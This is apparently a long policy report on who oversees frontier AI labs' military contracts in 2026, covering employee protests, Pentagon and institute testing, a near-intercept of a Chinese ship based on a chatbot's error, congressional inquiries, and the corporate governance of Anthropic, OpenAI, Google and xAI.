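The best-known case of employees changing a lab's military work happened at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the technology. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

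The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, and Palantir now builds Maven. Google became less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

Employees objected again in 2026. In late February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Some employees of both companies then supported Anthropic in a court brief, which Krumins and Ligon list under 13 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than they got. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work.

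The results were modest. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms after what Axios described as a widespread backlash, but users and civil-liberties lawyers were also complaining, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed. The D.C. Circuit accepted the employees' brief and later ruled against Anthropic. Google signed its classified agreement within days of the April letter, and nothing public suggests that the letter changed the terms.

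Employees had more leverage in 2018 because Maven was a small contract and few companies could match Google's researchers. By April 2026, several labs wanted to work for the Pentagon, and Google's managers had seen what happened to a company that refused. Secrecy also limits what employees can object to. They can read about a contract in the news, but most will never learn how the military uses the model.

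An engineer with a security clearance might learn of a misuse. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, so the engineer has a lawful way to report it without going to a newspaper. Any action then depends on those officials.

### What the Pentagon tests

The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested every new Claude model before the military could use it, and Anthropic could only respond to their feedback. Their testing was independent of the lab, and no other overseer in the table can test the model on military tasks before anyone relies on it.

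This account comes from Anthropic's evidence in the lawsuit, which the government did not rebut. It leaves out the results, the pass mark and whether any model has ever failed. The government also, in a way, undermined its own testers by arguing that Claude might contain hidden biases without explaining in its papers why the Pentagon's tests would miss them.

In June 2025, Claude also passed the government's strictest cloud-security reviews for unclassified work. Those reviews check whether outsiders can get at the data and aren't designed to check whether Claude's answers are right.

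Asked whether anyone had vetted the models before the four awards of July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office said it would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype stage and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the office should at least have promised to work with the labs on testing. He said that when he ran the centre, he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public an explanation of how testing worked.

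Shanahan also wanted to know whether the labs had given the Pentagon their model weights, because officials with the weights could examine a model far more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. Withholding the weights protects the company's most valuable property, but government testers probably then have to judge a model mainly by its answers.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these awards. She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in the 1980s so that someone other than the buyer would check whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. The office focuses on large weapons programmes and might never have looked at a chatbot, so the cut is better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities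 than of a gap in testing these four models.

The Pentagon's reply was reasonable for a prototype, since trials are meant to find a product's faults and the danger depends on the task. It became harder to defend once over a million people were using commercial models. When the department announced its classified agreements in May 2026, it cited as evidence of success the tens of millions of prompts staff had written and the hundreds of thousands of agents they had set up. Warren objected that these numbers measure only how much people use the tools. She asked Hegseth how the Pentagon validates the targeting information that AI produces.

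### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

A near-disaster in spring 2026 shows why testing a model before use is not enough. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

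*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the claim look like checked analysis. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

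Military officials caught the error, though late, and a lab almost certainly could not have caught it. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. A good test might have shown how often the chatbot makes such mistakes, but the officers who received the report would not have learned from the test that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

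The public learned of the episode months later, from four unnamed sources. It is unclear whether anyone told the chatbot's maker, which may be selling the same model to shipping companies and insurers.

### What the American and British institutes may test

CAISI, at the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute, at Britain's technology ministry, test frontier models but do not buy them for military use. Both rely on labs to volunteer early access. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and for weaknesses in safeguards. Neither can prohibit a release, and the British institute does not certify models as safe.

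The institutes can publish some of what they find. In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor released joint reports on new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation. When the institutes test an American lab's unreleased model, they have to protect trade secrets and withhold details that would help an attacker. A lab that disliked a report could also offer them less access next time.

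Neither CAISI nor the British institute has a general right to inspect a classified deployment. When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in its present form in June 2025, it gave the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations. CAISI also works with defence and intelligence agencies, so its staff may see more than they can publish. The British institute could inspect a US military system only if the Pentagon agreed to share it with an ally. The institutes' findings about a public model's abilities are still useful to the military, but they reveal little about how often a government version refuses requests.

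### The government as customer and regulator

The US government buys models from the labs and also decides what the labs may do. The Pentagon uses the models for military work, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, judges which models are dangerous enough for special treatment before release. The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and forced Fable off the market in June. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. As Director, he also oversees the intelligence agencies, which want to use these models.

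This arrangement can make officials too lenient towards a supplier they need. Senator Warren wrote in a letter that the Pentagon had reportedly given Grok classified access despite concerns from several agencies, including the NSA (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok*, 2026). The arrangement can also make officials too harsh. On 27 February, the president ordered civilian agencies to drop Anthropic because of a quarrel over a Pentagon contract, so the separation between departments did not protect the company.

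Labs that want contracts also have a reason to accept whatever safety measures officials favour and to keep their objections private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) describes companies discussing secret safety measures with the administration in August while proposing ways to keep federal contracts coming. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold 2026) reports that two months later, Democrats in Congress were still asking the White House for its unpublished framework.

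A regulator that is also a customer has some advantages. The NSA understands hacking better than a civilian inspector would, and a lab will answer a large buyer's questions when it might ignore a regulator's. But outsiders cannot see whether an official is acting as regulator or customer. Publishing the test results would help, because a lenient or vindictive decision is easier to recognise when the evidence behind it is public.

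### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to see the contracts. These are the main inquiries of 2026:

| Date | From | To | Main request | Reply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Warren | Hegseth and Altman | The terms offered to OpenAI and Anthropic; what OpenAI's staff can see and stop | 6 April |
| 25 March | Senator Mark Warner and others | AI companies | Whether a company must tell Congress about unlawful use | 3 April |
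| 6 July | Warren | Hegseth and seven companies | All eight classified-network contracts; how the Pentagon tests models | 20 July |
| Late October | Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia | President Trump | A private briefing on White House use of chatbots | 11 November |

Warren's March letter to Hegseth also asked what milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic, and whether the Pentagon used Claude in Iran after announcing the designation. By July, Warren wrote, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about its contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use". She wrote again to ask whether any company had obtained terms that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. In separate letters, Warren (2026) asked the other seven suppliers whether their safety teams could stop a use that crossed a red line. No answers to either round of letters appear to be public.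 Officials or companies may have replied privately, though she had asked for unclassified answers wherever possible.

Senator Warner's office (2026) reports that he and other senators asked what responsibility companies would have to notify Congress if the Pentagon used their products unlawfully. This question may matter most for a hybrid lab. A lab that noticed a breach could quietly end its contract, and legislators might never learn why.

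Raskin and Garcia wrote after reports that Trump had spent hours asking Grok for advice, including on how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they also cited the ship incident and the strike on the Iranian school. They raised the possibility that faulty AI advice contributed to the strike but offered no proof. It is unclear whether the White House gave them the briefing.

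The members who wrote these letters could not compel answers, because normally only a committee or its chair can issue a subpoena, and Raskin and Garcia were the senior minority members of their committees. Committees also have staff with security clearances and control over the Pentagon's budget, which gives them far more power than a member writing a letter. They could use that power when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

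Even a formal duty to inform Congress may produce little, as Hegseth's incomplete letters about Anthropic's designation showed.

The bill introduced in October by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would give the Pentagon more information about the labs. It covers companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour once they judged it material. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate. But these reports would cover only the lab's conduct, and the bill's reporting rules would not require the Pentagon to tell a lab or the public how it uses a model.

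### Courts, auditors and the press

A judge can order the government to stop and can review secret evidence in private. But someone with a legal injury has to sue first, and people whose records an AI model has searched on a classified network will seldom know it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them.

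Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it. Its San Francisco case made public Michael's memorandum, his emails with Amodei and most of what the public knows about Pentagon testing. Judges are more hesitant to intervene when a case involves military decisions. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it warned against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, two of its judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government.

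State auditors will have even less access. From January 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor without a security clearance cannot examine a classified deployment, and states cannot grant these clearances. A lab could also cite the law's exclusion for lawful federal activity. The auditor may still be able to find out whether the lab's safety framework covers government versions of its models, which none of the labs has made clear.

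Reporters cannot demand secret papers, but they have found out more than Congress has published. The Intercept (2026) got its 400 pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, though most of the important passages were blacked out. CNN's story about the ship depended on sources willing to talk. Neither outlet could stop what it reported on, but public criticism of OpenAI's contract in March led to new terms.

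### Is military oversight stronger than a company's?

Defenders of the Pentagon argue that a lab's limits are unnecessary as well as presumptuous. Thayer accepts that courts should review national-security decisions but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses. The armed forces already have their own law, and a soldier who breaks it can go to prison. Military lawyers advise on targets, and congressional committees can cut off funding. The Pentagon's inspector general can read secret files and question officers, whereas Anthropic could not see any of the military's prompts.

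This is largely right about formal powers. The inspector general's office has also shown that it will examine the Secretary himself. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had created a risk to American pilots by sending strike details over Signal, a commercial messaging app. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), she and other senators turned to the inspector general in August 2026 after the Pentagon and the White House would not explain recent awards to companies linked to the Trump family. That request is not specifically about AI, but the inspector general could examine a lab's contract in the same way.

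The argument is weaker when applied to how these bodies work now. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force a month later. The Secretary can also halt an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, although he must tell Congress. In her March letter to Hegseth, Warren cites reports of deep cuts to the Pentagon's offices for preventing and investigating civilian deaths. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is evidence for both sides, because officials stopped it, but only at the last stage.

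Military overseers also look mainly for misconduct, but a model may fail without anyone breaking a rule. The analyst who trusted the chatbot may have followed every procedure. An inspector can determine what the analyst did, but needs the lab's help to find out why the model misread the cargo and whether the next version will make the same mistake.

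## How the labs' present corporate structures handle the conflict

Outsiders can rarely stop a military use of a model, so safety governance depends largely on who inside the lab can refuse, change or end a military contract on safety grounds, and on who can overrule that person. At each lab the chief executive normally decides. The directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. The labs differ mainly in who elects the directors and what the directors must consider.

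| Lab | Who elects the directors? | Who could overrule the chief executive on a military contract? | Who outside the lab can enforce a safety purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the other three | The directors | Shareholders, in a narrow kind of lawsuit |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation elects all of them | The directors; the foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release | Shareholders, in the same way, and two state attorneys general |
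| Google | Alphabet's shareholders, with two founders holding just over half the votes | Alphabet's directors | Nobody |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk in control | In practice nobody, since Musk is also chief executive | Nobody |

### What public benefit corporation law requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to act in its shareholders' interests. Courts let them consider the long term, so they could turn down a weapons contract because it might drive away customers or staff. The refusal would be much harder to defend in court if they admitted making it despite believing that shareholders would lose by it.

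Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company avoid this difficulty because both are Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

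Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does not rank the three interests that directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't mention national security either, so a director has to treat it as part of one of them. A director could support a military contract by arguing that helping a democracy defend itself benefits humanity, or oppose it by arguing that refusing to assist mass surveillance does. A Delaware court would probably accept either argument, because the law protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

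Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2 per cent. The public benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public, so a hospital with a faulty model, or an American whose phone records the Pentagon has searched, cannot use this law against a lab. Shareholders who sue may want the opposite of what safety campaigners want, and could complain that the lab gave up too much revenue.

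The law allows directors to refuse a profitable contract on safety grounds but does not require them to. Because it leaves so much to their judgement, the choice of directors matters more than the wording of the company's stated purpose.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and advisers

Anthropic's main innovation was to add a trust to this legal form, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. This power grew in stages, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Trustees serve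 renewable one-year terms and choose their fellow trustees and successors.

The trust has five places. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four people who held them in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
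- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

The fifth seat was vacant. In January, Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

The trustees cannot cancel a Pentagon contract themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the share filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them. Until the listing, at least, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops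 (2026). It is unclear whether installing Claude Gov on a network that Anthropic cannot reach would count as such a transfer.

The founders control the vote for the other three directors. Since the listing in November, a company owned by the seven co-founders has held a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, so he needs the other founders' support. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

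If Amodei decided to accept an "any lawful use" clause, the trust's four directors could outvote him, and the founders' share would not let him remove them. The same directors could also order him to accept a clause he wanted to refuse, so the trust protects Anthropic's safety limits only as far as the trustees and their directors believe in them.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which would be a natural place to discuss such a clause. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic has not said whether the committee reviews military contracts.

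A third group, Anthropic's 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, gives advice on government work. Anthropic set it up on 27 August 2025, and its members include a former senator and a former intelligence chief. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described it mainly as a way to secure Anthropic's place in the defence market. Members with that background could tell Amodei how officers would use Claude and how the Pentagon might react to a refusal. But the council only advises, and nobody has said publicly what it recommended in February 2026.

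### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI began as a charity and is still controlled by one. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation held about a quarter of the Group's shares at that point, but it alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them at any time.

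The reorganisation needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI gave them several undertakings. Under one of these, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond public benefit corporation law. On paper it is stricter than the Delaware statute's rule for Anthropic's directors, who must always weigh those interests against safety.

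The undertaking is of limited help with a military contract. Directors first have to decide that the contract raises a safety or security issue. Most people would agree that an unreliable model directing weapons does. But a model that accurately analyses Americans' phone records may threaten civil liberties without being unsafe in the sense the attorneys general had in mind. Even if the directors treat the contract as a safety issue, the phrase "benefits all of humanity" gives them no more guidance about working with the Pentagon than Anthropic's purpose does.

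The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend the Group's board meetings but is not one of its directors. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA, was also a member of the committee at the time of the reorganisation. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release. It could presumably hold back the model for classified networks if it thought the model was too easy to misuse. Its power is less certain if OpenAI supplies a model already on public sale and the only objection is to how the Pentagon will use it.

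The Foundation's board could overrule the committee by changing its membership. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly every Foundation director also sits on the Group's board, so the Group's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decisions. The undertakings gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not also sit on the Group's board.

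Oversight by the two attorneys general is the most important difference between OpenAI's structure and Anthropic's. They don't need to own shares to take OpenAI to court if it breaks its promises. They are also elected officials with no Pentagon contract to protect. But neither has a right to see classified work, so they would be more useful if OpenAI weakened its safety committee than if someone misused a model on a classified network.

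### Google's subsidiary and DeepMind

Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware company with no public benefit in its charter. Sundar Pichai runs both. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control just over half the vote. They could replace the directors if they disliked a decision to accept or refuse a military contract.

Google sells to American government bodies through Google Public Sector, a subsidiary it set up in 2022. Having a separate company makes it easier to employ staff with security clearances and follow federal procurement rules. The subsidiary's managers could turn down a contract, but they run a sales business and Google could overrule them, so the subsidiary is not a check on Google's military work in the way a trust or foundation might be.

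Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, once tried to become such a check. When Google bought the London company in 2014, the founders got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, with a board that would not answer only to Google. Google rejected the proposal in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023. In February 2025, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post announcing the principles that no longer ruled out weapons.

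DeepMind has internal safety councils that review its research and models, but no public document gives them or Hassabis the right to refuse a Pentagon contract. Hassabis has considerable informal power because Google would not want to lose him. He may also have changed his mind about military work for good reasons. Either way, DeepMind's founders had no votes, so Google was able to abandon its promise to them without anyone's permission.

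### xAI inside a defence contractor

xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk held about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes before the merger and remains in control.

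The Pentagon was one of SpaceX's most important customers long before it bought access to Grok. In April 2025 the Space Force chose SpaceX for 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion, roughly thirty times the ceiling on xAI's prototype agreement. If xAI's staff wanted to refuse a military use of Grok, SpaceX's managers would have to consider whether the dispute could lose the company rocket contracts. Anthropic's safety team does not face this conflict.

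SpaceX also has more bargaining power than Anthropic, because the government has few other ways to reach orbit. When Trump threatened Musk's contracts in 2025, officials reviewed them and reportedly found that most were too important to cancel. Musk could probably insist on limits for Grok at less risk than Amodei took when he did so for Claude.

In 2022, Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people thought he had prevented an escalation of the war, and others thought he had let down a country defending itself. Nobody at SpaceX could overrule him. This structure can therefore produce a refusal as firm as Anthropic's, but the decision depends on one person's opinion, and no charter purpose requires that person to put safety first.

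### What explains the decisions of February 2026?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause on 26 February, and OpenAI signed its agreement the next day. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School, argues that the companies' structures help to explain the difference. In their view, Anthropic exists mainly to build safe AI, and its trust governs the company without taking profits. OpenAI's Foundation governs OpenAI but also receives money from the business, and its initial commitment is $25 billion for health, disease research and AI resilience. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a source of income for good causes, while Anthropic has to defend one as part of developing AI safely.

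Two other explanations are that each lab acted on its leaders' beliefs, and that each acted in its business interest. The three explanations predict different things about later disputes.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Structure | Anthropic keeps similar limits after its founders leave, and the trust's directors resist managers who want to give way |
| Founders | Anthropic's limits change when its leaders or their beliefs change, even if the trust stays the same |
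| Commercial position | A lab gives way once refusal threatens a large enough part of its income, whoever runs it |

The timing fits the structural explanation poorly. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board only when Narasimhan joined on 14 April. That was seven weeks after the refusal. Nobody has said publicly that the trustees asked for the refusal or were consulted about it. OpenAI signed even though its directors had already accepted a duty to ignore profit on safety issues. Anthropic's structure may still have had an indirect effect, by attracting staff and investors who expected the company to put safety first.

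Google and SpaceX fit the structural explanation better. Neither has a safety purpose in its charter or a body to defend one, and both accepted the Pentagon's terms. But they also fit the other explanations.

The case for the founders is that Amodei conducted the talks himself and defended the two limits as his own convictions. Formal control had little to do with it, since the founders had no extra votes in February. Months later, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the planned shares would be the first to give them any. Google's founders and Musk had far more voting power and did not use it to refuse. Founder control therefore makes the founders' opinions harder to overrule, whether or not they are cautious, and this helps safety governance only if those opinions are sound.

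The labs' commercial positions also explain much. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, many of which chose it partly for its reputation for caution, and the Pentagon contract was a small part of its income. OpenAI had no comparable place on classified networks and could gain one as Anthropic lost its own. Eldar and Ørberg add that OpenAI was under pressure to earn profits before a share sale that might value it at $1 trillion. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. It filed its confidential draft on 1 June, a week before OpenAI said it had done the same.

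The simplest version of the commercial explanation does not fit Google well. A $200 million contract matters less to Google than to any of the other labs, so Google should have found it easiest to refuse. But it had other reasons to avoid a quarrel, including its sales to the rest of the government and the federal antitrust cases against it. Anthropic kept its limits even after Hegseth had threatened much more than the contract, when a purely commercial company might have given way.

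The founders' beliefs seem to best explain Anthropic's decision, which its commercial position made affordable. Two decisions within two days cannot establish this. A better test would come if Amodei left and his successor wanted to accept the clause. If the trust's directors then stopped the successor, the structural explanation would look much stronger.

### Are the trusts and foundations too weak or too strong?

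In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper Gioino describes, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his doctoral student Idan Reiter argue that bodies of this kind can wreck the mission they are meant to protect. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the ice-cream company's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold Unilever investments in response, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell it there, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

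Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried thinks the attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. He also doubts that the 2025 reorganisation solved the problem, because the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the old ones. He does not expect the present directors to do anything drastic, since Altman selected them, but thinks the structure should also work with successors who get on less well.

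A military contract could easily set off another fight like the one in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, without much explanation. If the Foundation's directors ordered OpenAI to leave the Pentagon's networks against the wishes of Altman, the investors and most of the staff, they might lose control of the company even if they had the votes. Directors who remember 2023 may decide not to try. But employees will not always side with management. Many people at OpenAI supported Anthropic's limits in 2026, so directors who acted over surveillance might have found more allies than the 2023 board did.

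Critics from the AI safety world worry more that Anthropic's trust is too weak. Kingston thought the trustees of mid-2026 might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but seemed to represent the danger of losing control of AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about it. Stubbs, who joined in October, added scientific expertise but did not clearly fill that gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The mix of trustees is better suited to military contracts than this criticism suggests, because Fontaine and Stubbs both know national security well, but they may also be more sympathetic to the Pentagon than a specialist in AI risk would be.

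Critics have also complained about secrecy. Before the share filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and said its governing terms were undisclosed. A writer called loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. The filing has since provided much more detail about how the trust works.

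Anthropic replies that its trustees are a real check because they own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, points it stressed when announcing Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). This answers the worry that they will put profit first, but they may still be too cautious to confront the founders. When OpenAI reorganised, it replied that the non-profit remained in charge and would have more to spend on its mission as the business grew. That is true, but the arrangement also gives the non-profit a reason to want the business to grow.

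Neither the trustees nor the Foundation is known to have blocked a military contract. They may have influenced their labs in private, and their power can affect what managers propose even if they never use it. But the refusal in February did not test the trust, because a trustee who agreed with Amodei had no need to act.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Fried thought in June that Anthropic had the better structure because a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, which would discourage trustees from going too far. Anthropic's listing has since changed the balance of power, and Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors have lost much of the leverage that Fried valued, and the people best placed to overrule the trustees are the managers and staff whom the trustees are meant to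 check.

Investors also lost the right to elect their own director. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Shareholders now fill that seat in the general vote, which the founders control. According to the filing, buyers' votes will generally not affect the outcome. A fund manager who wants Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, or to give up military work entirely, can argue with the company but cannot outvote the founders.

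Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Previously they needed 2 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $30 billion at the price on 20 November, which only a few investors could have assembled. Now shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock can claim that the directors failed to balance profit, the interests of affected people and public benefit. They would probably lose, because the law gives directors much discretion. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, and shareholders may well bring one the next time Anthropic accepts or refuses a military contract.

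The listing brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs, by its own estimate, so it can better afford to lose a customer. It also strengthened the company's ties to its suppliers. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the sale at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares alongside the public offering. The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, but their contracts can give them more influence than votes would. Google tied $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Under terms like these, a refusal that cost Anthropic enough sales could also make it harder to get a supplier's funding.

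Zinner cautions that having such rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in 2026. If Anthropic has another dispute with the Pentagon, its largest shareholders will include companies that have already accepted the terms it refused.

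## Proposals for separating or managing the three roles

At every hybrid lab, the same chief executive and directors answer for the consumer app, the business contracts and the military work. Some proposals would divide these roles inside the company. Others would give the government more control over the models it uses, and others would have Congress set rules that no lab could negotiate away. Several of these proposals are specifically for AI labs. The rest are drawn by analogy from other industries, so how they would work at a lab is partly guesswork.

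### A defence subsidiary with its own board

Foreign-owned defence companies offer the closest working model for separating military work. BAE Systems, a British company, sells armoured vehicles and electronic-warfare equipment to the Pentagon through an American subsidiary that handles American secrets. The Pentagon allows this under a special security agreement, a contract that limits what the parent company can do.

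Under such an agreement, the parent appoints some of the subsidiary's directors, but outside directors must outnumber them. The Pentagon must approve the outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the parent. Together with the cleared managers, they form a committee that enforces the agreement. The Pentagon must also approve the subsidiary's plans for controlling technology, emails, visits between the two companies' staff, and any services the companies share, such as payroll or computing.

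If the Pentagon sees a greater danger, it can insist on a proxy agreement, under which the foreign owner transfers its voting rights to Americans with security clearances. They run the company almost as if they owned it. The foreign owner keeps the profits but has a say in only a few decisions, such as whether to sell or dissolve the business.

A lab could set up a defence subsidiary in either way, though nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for one. The subsidiary would employ the cleared engineers, sign the Pentagon contracts and decide which military uses to accept. An information barrier, meaning rules and separate systems that stop one part of a company from seeing another part's information, would keep its staff from seeing civilian customers' data. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, an economic analysis on a personal blog, argues that labs will have to build much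 of this anyway, because classified work needs its own recruitment, buildings and security. By its figures, the government takes an average of 243 days to process a clearance.

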